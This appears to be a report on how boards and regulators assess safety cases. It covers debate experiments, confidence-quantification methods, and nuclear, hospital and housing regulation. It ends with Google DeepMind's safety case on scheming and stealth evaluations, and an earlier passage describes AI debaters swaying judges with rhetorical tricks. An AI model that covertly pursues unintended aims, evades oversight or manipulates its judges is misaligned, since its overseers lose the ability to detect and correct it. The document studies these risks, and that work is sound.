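Debate works only if the better argument tends to win, and presentation can interfere with that. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI debaters argue about who was guilty in four detective stories, and 369 people who had not read the stories chose between two suspects. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an opening point that would influence how people judged the rest. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

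Only 30% of the judges could tell which side had used a trick, and those who could were less likely to agree with that side. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Those who focused on evidence may simply have been better judges, so telling a board to do the same might not produce the same gain.

Judges were also right more often when the side with the true answer spoke first (63% against 41%). Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the two where it spoke first may just have been easier.

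### How a board differs from these judges

The judges had no stake in the answer, and some earned a bonus for being right. A company's board usually has commercial reasons to want a release approved. It also knows before it reads the safety case that the developer thinks the system is safe. Recchia and colleagues call this "implicit consultancy" because the reader has in effect already heard from one adviser, whatever procedure follows. A regulator has less to gain from approval but also knows the developer's view beforehand.

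Boards can take longer than the judges, who spent about 7 to 20 minutes on a question, but boards also have far more to read. The extra time may not help a board that spends it looking for reassurance, as the freelancers seem to have done.

The judges mostly worked alone, while a board decides as a group and can hire help. When Carro and colleagues combined separate votes after a debate, giving more weight to confident voters, the groups were right 65% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy (63% before, 62% after), which is a reason for board members to write down their own verdicts before they talk. A board can also appoint somebody to argue against approval, which would move it from relying on a single adviser towards hearing a debate. The opponent would need the same access to the evidence as the safety case's author, and enough skill to use it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable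 Experts*, 46% of the errors after human debates came from mistakes by the debater arguing for the truth.

Boards and regulators can ask questions, but this may not help them. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, judges with a single adviser gained nothing from being able to ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical study of how a person can check one model's answer in rounds, finds that whether questioning works depends on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. If a false claim had a 50% chance of surviving each of five independent questions, it would survive all five about 3% of the time. Asking more questions would not give this benefit to a board member who misunderstands every answer in the same way.

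In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people sometimes reached the right answer by getting a mistaken model to contradict itself, but this would not have worked on an adviser with a consistent story. None of these judges could order new evidence, but the board considering Model M could refuse to vote until the developer had repeated the February tests.

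## Twelve methods for putting a number on confidence

A board that has no time to check every step of a safety case may ask how confident it can be in the top claim. If the answer were a single figure, the board could compare it with a pass mark and record it as the reason for its decision. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate such a figure since the 1990s. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them, taken from fifteen papers. The papers on seven of the methods present the figure as a basis for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use. The papers on five suggest that analysts will judge arguments more accurately with the method than without it.

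### How the figures are calculated

In most of the methods, an analyst rates the evidence at the bottom of the argument, and a formula uses those ratings to calculate confidence in the top claim.

Five of the twelve use a Bayesian network. The analyst gives each claim at the bottom a probability. Each higher claim has a table stating how likely it is for every combination of the claims beneath it. Hobbs and his co-author Lloyd illustrated this with a product's safety manual and the claim that programmers have the information they need. The manual is 80% likely to define the limits on development and 80% likely to define the product's scope. The claim is certain if the manual defines both, 60% likely if it defines only the limits, 40% likely if it defines only the scope, and 24% likely if it defines neither. (A third condition is certain to hold.) If the two definitions are independent, the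 probability of the claim is:

0.64 × 100% + 0.16 × 60% + 0.16 × 40% + 0.04 × 24% = 81%

The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs to such networks are usually expert judgements, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for them.

Six methods use Dempster-Shafer theory or a closely related theory. They split an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. An ordinary probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly divided or that there is none. In these methods, evenly divided evidence gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while no evidence gives 0, 0 and 1.

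Suppose an analyst rates a fault tree at 0.7 belief, 0.1 disbelief and 0.2 uncertainty, and a test report on the same claim at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. One of the methods combines the two beliefs like this:

(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.815

The first bracket adds up the cases where both sources support the claim, or where one supports it and the other is uncertain. The second removes the cases where they contradict each other. The result is higher than either belief alone because the sources mostly agree. This increase is reasonable if the sources are independent, but not if the same engineer made the same mistake in both.

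The remaining method takes a weighted average, and several of the others also use averages at some steps.

### Averages and products

Suppose that a system is safe only if ten premises are all true, and that nine are certain and one is false. An equal-weight average gives 0.9, although the system is unsafe. If each premise is instead 95% likely to be true and the premises are independent, the average is 0.95, but the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

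The average does not reflect that the system needs every premise to be true. A board that sees an average of 0.9 cannot tell whether all ten premises are slightly doubtful or one of them is false. The figure of 0.60 does not account for any connection between the premises. If all ten rest on the same scoring software, they may be true or false together, and the probability that all ten are true could be as high as 0.95. If no two of them can be false together, that probability is 0.50. Neither calculation accounts for a premise that the author forgot, or for how many people would die if the conclusion were wrong.

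### The search for counterexamples

Graydon and Holloway first repeated each method's worked example to check that they understood the method. They reproduced ten of the twelve, some only in part. (*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* describes this as "minimal success", which is too harsh.) They then altered the examples, keeping the original formulas and weights where they could, and looked for results that nobody should believe.

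They found such results for nine methods. The other three may not be sound either. Two of those papers had no reproducible example, and the third was the one about the safety manual, whose claims were too unclear to build a sensible variant from.

The easiest counterexample to follow concerns the weighted average, which Yamamoto proposed in 2015. An analyst scores each claim from −2 ("strongly unsatisfied") through 0 ("unknown") to 2 ("strongly satisfied"). Graydon and Holloway applied this to an invented system with ten hazards:

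- The top claim is that the system is safe. It depends equally on two claims, that engineers have found all the significant hazards and that they have dealt with every hazard they found.
- The claim about dealing with hazards depends equally on ten further claims, one for each hazard.
- Everything scores 2 except the claim about the tenth hazard. The only evidence for that claim is the opinion of the responsible engineer, who thinks the hazard is probably not under control. It scores −1.

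The score for dealing with the hazards is (9 × 2 − 1) ÷ 10 = 1.7, and the score for the top claim is (2 + 1.7) ÷ 2 = 1.85. The nearest point on the scale is "strongly satisfied", although the person who knows the tenth hazard best thinks it is probably still dangerous.

Next, they described the first nine hazards as one broad hazard. The system and the evidence stayed the same, but the score for dealing with the hazards fell to (2 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5 and the top score to (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, which is only "satisfied". Splitting the nine hazards into 99 narrow ones would instead raise the top score to 1.985, so a developer could improve its score by describing the same hazards in more detail.

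The papers offer no rule for choosing weights, and wherever they weight a list of hazards in an example, they use equal weights. The tenth hazard could be given more weight, but an analyst who knew to do that would already have found the problem. Yamamoto offered the method for evaluating designs, though, and set no pass mark.

More elaborate mathematics did not prevent similar results:

| Type of method | Change to the example | Confidence before | Confidence after |
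|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster-Shafer | Operating records show that one of 21 hazards occurs far more often than the limit allows | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| Dempster-Shafer | Confidence that the system meets one of its four safety requirements falls from very high to very low | Very high | Very high |
| Bayesian network | A critical sensor fails more often than the limit allows | High | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 90.0% | 86.4% |

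The last row is especially relevant to readers of safety cases. If readers were almost certain that a list had gaps like the one in the Nimrod safety case, they would have little reason to believe the top claim.

Another method rates confidence in the hazard list by asking whether different people wrote and checked it, and whether there is a named manager, attendance records and information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined applying it to two engineers with a long, well-documented history of incompetence. The answer to every question is "absolutely", even the last, because a record of incompetence is information about competence. The method therefore gives very high confidence.

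A counterexample shows that a method can go wrong, but not how often. Graydon and Holloway accept that a flawed method might still do better on average than the alternatives. But they argue that its proponents have to show this with experiments or historical records, and that almost none had tried.

### Two attempts at validation

Only two of the twelve proposals came with any such evidence. For one, the researchers presented their checklist method to 21 safety experts and asked whether it would make assessments more accurate. Thirteen agreed and eight were neutral. The experts had no results to judge by, so their answers show only that the idea sounded sensible to most of them.

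*Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) describes a method for telling non-experts how convincing an argument is when it is too complex for them to analyse. An assessor gives a verdict on each piece of evidence (acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable) and one of six levels of confidence in that verdict. Software turns these words into belief functions, combines them, and turns the result back into words such as "with high confidence tolerable".

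The method takes a weighted average of the confidence in each premise if each supports part of the conclusion, and multiplies these values if the conclusion needs every premise. Graydon and Holloway tried the multiplying version on a system with 20 hazards. The assessor had very high confidence or certainty that 17 of them were under control and high confidence about the other three, yet the method gave very low confidence in the system's safety. They call this implausible, but it is less so than they suggest, because many small independent doubts add up, as the figure of 0.60 shows. Their stronger objection is that the method gave the same answer when the assessor was certain about 19 hazards and had almost no evidence about the twentieth. A board would want to know which situation it was in, because it would need better evidence on many hazards in the first case and work on only one in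 the second.

For the experiment, 31 master's students in information technology attended a two-hour lecture and then each read five short arguments. The researchers told them how good the premises were, and the students rated the conclusions. Each student gave 50 ratings and later repeated ten of them. The researchers used the answers to adjust the formulas and then measured how closely the formulas matched the answers.

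The students' repeated ratings typically differed from their first ones by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on the scale, depending on the type of argument and whether the rating was a verdict or a level of confidence. The formulas' results differed from the students' ratings by 0.7 to 1.1 steps, so the method predicted a student's answer almost as well as the student's own earlier answer did. One step is a lot on such short scales, since it is the difference between "tolerable" and "opposable".

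Cyra and Górski call the match between the formula's results and the students' answers "accuracy", but nobody in the experiment knew how strong the arguments really were. If people misjudge arguments, a formula fitted to their answers will reproduce their mistakes. The researchers analysed only 24 of the questionnaires. They dropped some because they were incomplete, one because the student had cheated, and others because the answers were unreasonable, such as high confidence in a conclusion whose premises deserved rejection. These exclusions made sense for adjusting a formula, but they removed the people who had understood least, and a board may include such people.

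### What practitioners do instead

The same interviews with 19 practitioners that covered their use of diagrams also asked how they decide whether to believe a safety case. All 19 relied on review by other people, 12 had searched for defeaters and nine used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* reports several reasons:

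- Nobody knows whether the methods work. Some thought a baseless number worse than none, because managers are used to trusting numbers from engineers.
- The result is hard to interpret. Ten of the 19 raised problems of this type, such as whether 0.82 is enough to put a system into service and whether 0.87 would be.
- It is hard to defend. One participant imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident that the system would not harm anyone, and then having to explain where the figure came from.
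- It takes too much work. One recent Dempster-Shafer method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. A real case with 500 claims would need at least 1,500 numbers, and somebody would have to justify them all.

The one clear supporter had found that experts give useful answers when they react to a rough starting estimate rather than come up with a probability themselves.

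The interviewers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold for the whole profession. A preference for review also does not show that review works. One participant thought that colleagues relied on it too heavily, and the two trained reviewers of the air traffic cases mostly found different faults. Still, a written review has an advantage over a score, because a board can ask the reviewer about a particular objection. Fourteen of the 19 participants used their assessment results to communicate with managers, customers and other stakeholders, but only six mentioned using them to support a decision to put a system into service.

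### Logic first, numbers afterwards

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that no single measurement can express confidence in a safety case. They say a reviewer should first decide, yes or no, whether the argument is sound, meaning that each claim follows necessarily from the claims beneath it and the evidence at the bottom is strong enough to pass a threshold. The reviewer also looks for defeaters and either resolves them or records them as remaining risks. The reviewer gives a probability only to a case that passes, as a supplement to the verdict.

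Under this rule, nobody would calculate a score for the system with ten hazards, because the claim about the tenth lacks adequate support. The case for Model M would also fail, because the February test is outdated.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply to Graydon and Holloway that this restriction eliminates many of the difficulties when combined with cautious formulas and a limit of five kinds of step. They seem right about the worst difficulty, in which good evidence about some hazards hides bad evidence about another. But the approach does not make the inputs trustworthy, and people still have to judge whether each step is sound. If a reviewer misses a fault, the board receives a probability that looks better supported than it is.

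Their way of weighing evidence could help a board even without a formula. They judge a result by how much it raises the probability of a claim, not by how high the probability is afterwards. Suppose a board member thinks it 90% likely that Model M is harmless, both before and after reading the test report. The report has added nothing, although "90% confident after testing" sounds impressive. This could happen if the test tasks were so hard that a dangerous model would fail them too.

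They see two main uses for the probabilities. One is helping a company decide how much assurance is worth paying for in a less critical system. The other is weighing doubts that nobody can remove. For example, a system built to survive two faults might meet a third, and reviewers can estimate how likely that is and how bad the result would be. They also want every evaluation to end with a written "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators describe their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision. A board would find much more to question in such a statement than in a percentage.

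This standard may be hard to meet for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons to believe claims about a machine-learning system after it has been built, because it lacks the design and structure that could provide those reasons. If so, a safety case for a frontier AI model might never reach the stage at which they would allow a number for confidence in it.

A board cannot work out how large a risk is from a confidence figure alone, even a trustworthy one. Suppose a board is 95% confident in a safety case which concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is within the limit sketched by Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million per year. Suppose also that the risk would be one in 10,000 per year if the case were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 200,000 per year, roughly 50 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% chance that the case is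 wrong.

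## British nuclear sites, hospitals and high-rise housing

Practitioners rarely calculate confidence in a real safety case, so boards and regulators mostly depend on people who read the case and judge it. Britain's nuclear, hospital and high-rise housing sectors have used safety cases with very different readers.

| Sector | Authors | Readers | What the readers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear sites | The company that runs the site, often with consultants | Specialist inspectors | Withhold permission to go ahead |
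| Hospitals (a trial from 2011 to 2016) | Teams of clinical staff | The hospital's executives and board | Provide money and support |
| High-rise housing | The landlord | Teams from the Building Safety Regulator | Refuse the building a certificate |

### How nuclear inspectors read a safety case

Several people should check a safety case before an inspector from ONR, the nuclear regulator, reads it. According to ONR's *LC 14*, a guide to the licence condition on safety documents, the company's own staff review it first. If the work is especially hazardous, people who neither wrote the case nor run the plant then assess it, and a nuclear safety committee considers it. The amount of review depends on how much harm could follow if the work went wrong, not on the risk the authors calculated. This is sensible because authors who overlook a hazard will underestimate the risk, and if review depended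 on their estimate, their case would get less scrutiny when it needed more.

In *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, Dallas (2022) warns ONR's inspectors against reading safety cases passively. Before studying the documents closely, an inspector works out what a good case on that subject would have to cover, then compares the case with those expectations and updates them while learning more about the plant. Dallas argues that this independent thinking is especially good at revealing omissions, which are often the most serious faults and which authors seldom mention.

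Listing the necessary evidence before reading the argument might have helped the judges in Ought's experiment, who saw only the author's claim tree and often failed to notice that key evidence was missing. An inspector who wrote "test both skills on the version for release" before opening the case for Model M could compare the case with that note, and would probably see that one of the tests was out of date.

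Inspectors can seldom read a whole submission. They survey the main claims and arguments, then take samples, mostly from areas that are important, new or uncertain. Dallas recommends "deep thin slice" sampling, in which the inspector follows one narrow matter through several layers of references to the original evidence. An inspector short of time should take fewer samples rather than examine each one less deeply.

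Inspectors also compare the documents with the actual plant, and Dallas considers three or four samples enough for most such inspections. In the Nimrod safety case, where 40% of the hazards were still open, four hazards picked at random would have had an 87% chance of including at least one open hazard (1 − 0.6⁴). If only one claim in 50 is faulty, four random picks have an 8% chance of including it. Inspectors should do better than this because they choose the important areas, but sampling is still much more likely to expose habitual poor work than a single mistake. Dallas seems to be looking for habitual poor work, since he tells inspectors who find a weakness to take more samples and see how far it extends.

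Dividing a case between specialists can also leave gaps. An expert on structures and an expert on electrical systems may each assume that the other will deal with a point where their subjects meet, so ONR wants them to agree in advance who covers what. ONR can divide cases this way because it employs people with deep technical knowledge of many subjects, which a new AI regulator may struggle to match.

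All of this is guidance, so it shows what ONR wants its inspectors to do, not how many faults they find. Inspectors also rate a submission green, amber or red, partly on whether it is intelligible, complete and balanced. These ratings measure the quality of the document and the company behind it, not how well the inspectors understood it.

### What makes a nuclear case usable

ONR expects a safety case to be "accessible to and understandable by all of its users". These include the people who operate and maintain the plant, the managers who rely on the case to make decisions, and the engineers who keep it up to date. Each layer of documents should be in language that its readers understand. ONR also lists symptoms of a case that people cannot use:

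- The language is too technical for its users.
- The top document contains too much detail.
- Readers cannot trace a claim through the argument to the evidence.
- The separate documents do not work together as a whole.

ONR suggests that the writers of unintelligible cases may have left users out of the work or never run a usability test. Such a test would provide evidence of whether users understand the case. For example, a writer could ask a shift manager to find the temperature at which the plant has to shut down and explain the reason for the limit. ONR's other expectations concern the document, and an inspector can only estimate whether someone else would understand it.

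The company that owns a safety case also has to understand its assumptions and limits, and needs enough technical ability to judge what contractors write. In June 2026 ONR added that companies should be open about any use of AI in drafting a case, building its argument or analysing safety, and should check that the result is suitable. This partly addresses Barrett and colleagues' worry that AI can produce coherent documents that nobody has understood. But disclosure only helps an inspector decide where to look, and somebody at the company still has to be able to explain the argument.

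### The taskforce's complaint about length

The economist John Fingleton, who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, reported in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* that safety cases had become longer, more complex and more technical (Fingleton, 2025). Companies overcomplicated their cases to avoid challenge from the regulator, and both sides outsourced much of the assessment to consultants, who had no incentive to simplify it. The safety cases, environmental assessments and planning applications for nuclear projects often came to tens of thousands of pages. Fingleton thought this might defeat the purpose of a safety case, because people could not "see the wood for the trees". Haddon-Cave had used the same phrase about military safety cases 16 years earlier.

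Fingleton describes poor understanding as both a cause and a result of long safety cases. He blames their growth partly on weak oversight and "limited understanding of operational realities", and says that a shortage of experienced staff can make decisions too cautious. This is plausible, because deciding that a hazard is too minor to discuss at length takes knowledge and confidence. An author who lacks them will include everything, which makes the case harder for the next reader to understand.

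Outsourcing can also separate the person who understands a safety case from the person who decides on it. Fingleton found this problem especially serious at the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, which relied heavily on contractors. ONR lets contractors advise its inspectors but not make regulatory decisions. This keeps inspectors responsible for the decisions, but an inspector who depends on a contractor's report is in much the same position as a board that depends on an executive summary.

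The taskforce based its findings on written evidence, workshops and site visits, and did not attribute individual responses, so that people could speak openly. Its findings are fairly good evidence that many people in the industry find safety cases too long and complicated. They are weaker evidence that readers misunderstand safety cases, because the taskforce inferred this without testing anyone. The taskforce's job was to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper without compromising safety, and some of those who gave evidence would benefit from writing less. Fingleton said that the sector had an excellent safety record, so overlong cases have not had obvious consequences for safety.

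Fingleton recommended that companies write shorter cases for their own use, that the people closest to the hazards lead the effort to simplify them, and that regulators challenge unnecessary complexity. This matches most of what Haddon-Cave wanted for aircraft. ONR's official position was already that companies write submissions for their own organisations and not for the regulator, as Dallas had told inspectors in 2022, but it is evidently hard to get companies to believe this.

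For defence sites, Fingleton also wanted to stop several groups from examining the same technical details. The first group of reviewers would do most of the technical work, a second would check the process and examine selected high-risk areas, and an independent third would check the management arrangements. This could save a lot of effort, but Fingleton does not seem to weigh the risk of missing faults. Haddon-Cave had criticised military audits for concentrating on the process. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers found mostly different faults, so a second technical review that looks like duplication may still find new ones.

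The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. Its *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) describes safety cases as "excessively detailed" and promises concise, practical ones that the companies themselves own and understand. Ministers left this to the industry and its regulators, and asked the regulators to publish revised guidance in December 2026. ONR has announced its own reset of safety cases, and its June 2026 guide merges two older guides and removes repetition. But ONR says the new guide does not fundamentally change the standards it expects, apart from the advice on AI. Counting pages will show fairly soon whether the cases have become shorter. To find out whether people understand them better, ONR or the companies would have to ask the people who use them questions about their own plant.

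### What hospital teams learned

Hospitals had almost no experience of safety cases when the Safer Clinical Systems programme began in 2011. A team at Warwick University had developed the programme from methods used in hazardous industries, and nine National Health Service sites took part. Each site chose a clinical pathway, the steps by which patients receive a certain kind of care. One studied prescribing for patients with an acute illness, and another studied the handover of patients between daytime and night-time staff. Each site's team had to write a safety case for its pathway, intended mainly for the hospital's executives and board.

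Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023) evaluated the programme in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*. They conducted 143 interviews, including 15 with executives or board members, observed the work for more than 850 hours and analysed 13 safety cases. One site struggled with the programme and never finished what would have been the fourteenth. The Health Foundation, a charity, funded both the programme and the evaluation, but the findings are mixed, so this probably did not distort them much.

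To write the cases, the teams mapped each step of the pathway and asked colleagues how they really worked. One participant said that people who had been at the hospital for years still discovered things they hadn't known were happening. The teams found hazards that nobody had seen before, and most came to value the method. Nobody who wrote the Nimrod safety case had consulted front-line staff in this way.

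The teams could deal with some of the hazards themselves, such as poor communication or confusion about who was responsible for a task. They could not fix others, including staff shortages, incompatible computer systems and delays in discharging patients. Some teams described these problems in their safety cases in the hope that senior managers would act. But an observer noted that one group discussed changes it wanted to make, decided they were impossible and did not write them down. A board that read only the finished document would not have known about those changes.

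This evidence concerns the authors' understanding and comes mainly from their own accounts. It is still fairly convincing, because the teams could point to particular hazards they had found. It also supports the older claim that a good safety case used to show that its authors understood their system. But the teams gained this understanding by mapping the pathway and talking to colleagues, so a board member who receives the finished document does not automatically gain it too.

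### How the hospital cases varied

The 13 safety cases had little in common except their purpose. Liberati and colleagues could count the hazards in 11 of them and the high-risk hazards in eight.

| Feature | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the main text | 20 | 14–40 |
| Pages including summary and appendices | 43 | 14–360 |
| Hazards or ways in which the pathway could fail | 22 | 5–99 |
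| High-risk hazards | 7.5 | 4–36 |

Some cases were clear, well organised and precise about their evidence, and others were hard to follow. Most described the hazards much better than they argued that the pathway was safe. The programme required each team to claim how safe its pathway currently was and explain why readers should trust that claim. No case contained an unambiguous claim with a strong argument behind it. Some teams listed what they had done instead of saying how safe the pathway had become. Others compared the risk from each hazard before and after their changes but drew no conclusion about the whole pathway. No case explicitly discussed whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable, the usual standard in British safety law. Some of the claimed improvements failed statistical checks.

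Lack of skill explains part of this, since clinical staff wrote the cases on top of their jobs and the work was unfamiliar to them. But some pathways were probably not safe enough to support the claim. One team reported that its pathway could fail in 99 ways, that reliability was still unacceptable and that the pathway needed a radical redesign. A regulator would consider this a failed safety case, but it gave the board the most important fact about the pathway. Other teams were less open about the risks that remained. Anyone who judged the cases only by whether they reached a favourable conclusion would have preferred those less open ones.

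### How hospital boards received bad news

One team told its board directly that its safety case showed the hospital's processes were unsafe. A participant called this brave and thought it had alerted people to the problem. Some senior leaders also welcomed the safety cases. One said a safety case would be easier to respond to than the other data they received on quality and safety, and that an unsafe part of the system would always become a priority.

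Other leaders doubted this. One compared safety spending to pedestrian crossings, which councils fund only after somebody has died. Hospitals had too little money to deal with every risk, and those that had already harmed patients could easily take precedence over risks identified only in an analysis. This leader seems to have understood the safety case well and was explaining why the hospital might not act on it. Some problems were also too big for a single board to solve without money or cooperation from the whole health service.

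Boards had reasons to be uneasy about learning of such risks. They must by law act on safety risks they are told about, so a safety case for one pathway could draw money away from a worse danger that nobody had analysed. One leader feared a "perfect patch" in one place while everything else was terrible. Another worried about what the media would do with the documents. Writing a case for every pathway would not solve the problem, because a hospital has hundreds of pathways and one leader pointed out that nobody would read that many cases. A hundred cases at the median length of 43 pages would come to about 4,300 pages.

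One senior leader could not see how a safety case differed from the hospital's risk register, a list of known risks and the measures against them. The leader may have been describing the hospitals' documents accurately, rather than misunderstanding what a safety case is. A safety case differs from a risk register mainly because it includes an argument leading to a conclusion about the whole system, and this argument was the weakest part of the cases these hospitals produced.

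Liberati and colleagues did not test whether executives could follow the safety cases or find faults in them. Their study is more informative about what happens after a board understands that a system is unsafe, when it may still lack the money, authority or incentive to change it. They also could not establish whether the programme made patients safer, partly because of problems with the data on processes and results.

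### High-rise housing after Grenfell

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The Building Safety Act 2022 then required safety cases from people with much less technical support than nuclear companies have. The requirement covers residential buildings in England that have at least two homes and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Each building has a principal accountable person, which may be a private landlord, a local council or a company run by the residents.

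Landlords submit a safety case report, which summarises the full safety case. The report has to show that the landlord has taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent a fire from spreading or the structure from failing, and to limit the harm if either happens (Building Safety Regulator, *Safety case research*). Landlords have had to prepare for this since January 2024, but they submit the report only when the regulator tells them to apply for a building assessment certificate (Building Safety Regulator, *Building Assessment Certificates for higher-risk buildings*).

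Landlords submitted 1,454 safety cases in the first year, according to Apps's *A new phase in the building safety crisis* in the magazine Inside Housing. The regulator refused most of the first cases it assessed. The early figures below come from Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator rejects nearly 75% of cases in early figures*, and the later ones from a company blog by Brocade that reported the regulator's reply to a freedom of information request.

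| Period | Decisions | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 July 2025 | 170 | 125 | 74% |
| From then until the reply of May 2026 | 842 | 533 | 63% |
| Total | 1,012 | 658 | 65% |

The middle row is the difference between the two published totals, so it is correct only if the regulator counted both the same way. If it did, the refusal rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Landlords may have learned from the early refusals, or the regulator may have moved on to simpler buildings.

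According to *Building Assessment Certificates* (McGrory and Roshan, 2025), a presentation by two of the regulator's policy advisers, assessors examine the safety case report, how the landlord plans to involve residents and how it reports dangerous incidents. A landlord with a good report could therefore be refused on other grounds, so the figures do not establish that most landlords cannot write an adequate one. The regulator gives each refused landlord the reasons but, as Brocade points out, has not added them up, so the totals do not show how many refusals were due to a poor argument, missing evidence or a real danger in the building.

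The results for different types of landlord do not show whether expertise matters either. The regulator approved 35% of the applications it decided, but only 19% of those from resident management companies and 16% of those from companies that residents had set up under their legal right to manage a building. The directors of such companies may have no professional knowledge of fire safety. But the regulator also approved only 20% of applications from councils, which employ housing professionals. Brocade suspects that the councils' rate was low because of the age and complexity of their buildings and the order in which the regulator assessed them. The figures also do not identify which landlords used a professional managing agent, so they cannot be used to compare professionals' reports with those by amateurs.

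The public can easily misread these decisions. Inside Housing described the certificate as confirmation that a building is safe to occupy, so a reader might well infer that the regulator had found 125 buildings unsafe. The Building Safety Regulator's page for residents says that a refusal "does NOT automatically mean the building is unsafe", but that the landlord was not fully meeting its legal duties when the regulator assessed it. Certificates and refusals are both judgements of the landlord's case, not direct measurements of the danger to residents. This misunderstanding is about the verdict, which most people will see, rather than the safety case report.

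In 2026 the regulator changed its approach. Its chair, Lord Roe, admitted in Fire Safety Matters' *Change of approach for HRB assessments at BSR* that refusal rates and decision times had fallen short of expectations, and that the first round had brought landlords significant challenges and costs. Every landlord must still prepare a safety case report, whether or not the regulator has asked to see it.

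### Training, dialogue and the power to refuse

Training helped the hospital teams to start but did not make them proficient. In the first phase they received in-person training, a reference manual, telephone support and advice from clinicians and other experts. In the second phase they were still unsure how to write a safety case and how much of the hospital it should cover. Liberati and colleagues concluded that hospitals would need dedicated staff with the right expertise, as hazardous industries have. All this help was for the teams writing the safety cases, although the executives and board members were just as new to safety cases.

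Landlords have had less intensive help. The Building Safety Regulator's *Help to prepare safety case reports* gives examples of common problems in existing buildings and flowcharts of reasonable steps to take. McGrory and Roshan gave their presentation as a webinar for less experienced landlords. The published refusal figures do not separate landlords who used this help from those who did not.

Results are more encouraging in another part of the regulator's work, the approval of building projects before construction starts. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) reports that approval rates rose in every category, reaching 85% for repairs to existing buildings. The increase followed better guidance and more contact with applicants. But the regulator had also improved its processes and introduced a plan for repairs to the outside of buildings, so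 nobody can say how much the guidance contributed. Applicants may also have learned what the regulator wants without understanding their buildings any better.

Dallas says that an inspector often understands a nuclear safety case faster when the company presents it at a meeting. The danger is that the presentation will be accepted in place of the evidence, as the customer did at the Nimrod handover. ONR's inspectors therefore have to be cautious about anything a company tells them without written support. If the point is central to the case, the company has to supply evidence, even if that means repeating the original work. An inspector may accept a spoken assurance on a lesser point, for instance if it is a plain matter of fact or comes from a competent person with direct knowledge. The record should name whoever gave the assurance, partly to remind them that they are responsible for it.

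Dialogue can also hide how poor the original document was. ONR therefore rates the version the company formally submitted and gives no credit for improvements that inspectors prompted later. If a case needed major changes before ONR could approve it, inspectors should find out why the company's own checks failed. A board could copy this by keeping the first draft of a safety case and the reviewer's objections along with the final version.

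The hospital trial had no regulator who could refuse a case, and Liberati and colleagues think leaders may have felt less pressure to act as a result. A nuclear inspector can reject a submission that is too badly organised to assess, and has to tell the company what is wrong with it. In serious cases ONR can order a plant to shut down, which gives companies a strong reason to answer an inspector's questions. Each refusal by the Building Safety Regulator also comes with a compliance notice that the landlord has to display in the building.

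The same power can discourage companies from speaking up. Fingleton found that nuclear companies rarely contested a regulator's decision because they feared delay and damage to their reputation. One told the taskforce that it had not adopted building with prefabricated modules, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said the company had never asked about using them.

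## Google DeepMind's safety case and its outside review

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out a safety case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The case rests on an inability argument, the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time, lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. Six people later reviewed the case, working mostly from published documents. Unlike a nuclear inspector, they had no power to send the company back for more evidence.

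### Two routes to one conclusion

The top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm when Google used it internally, even if it was misaligned, meaning that it had aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind therefore did not have to show that the model's aims were good, which is harder. The argument depends on two capabilities. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight without anyone noticing. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of one's own setting. In outline, the argument runs:

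1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

DeepMind argued that a model would need stealth by comparing it to an employee. It said that oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those employees. It cited expert consensus to support the need for situational awareness.

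The evidence for the second premise came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model had to achieve a forbidden goal without raising suspicion. Most of the awareness tests checked whether the model detected that its settings were preventing it from finishing a task. Given 50 attempts at each test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests.

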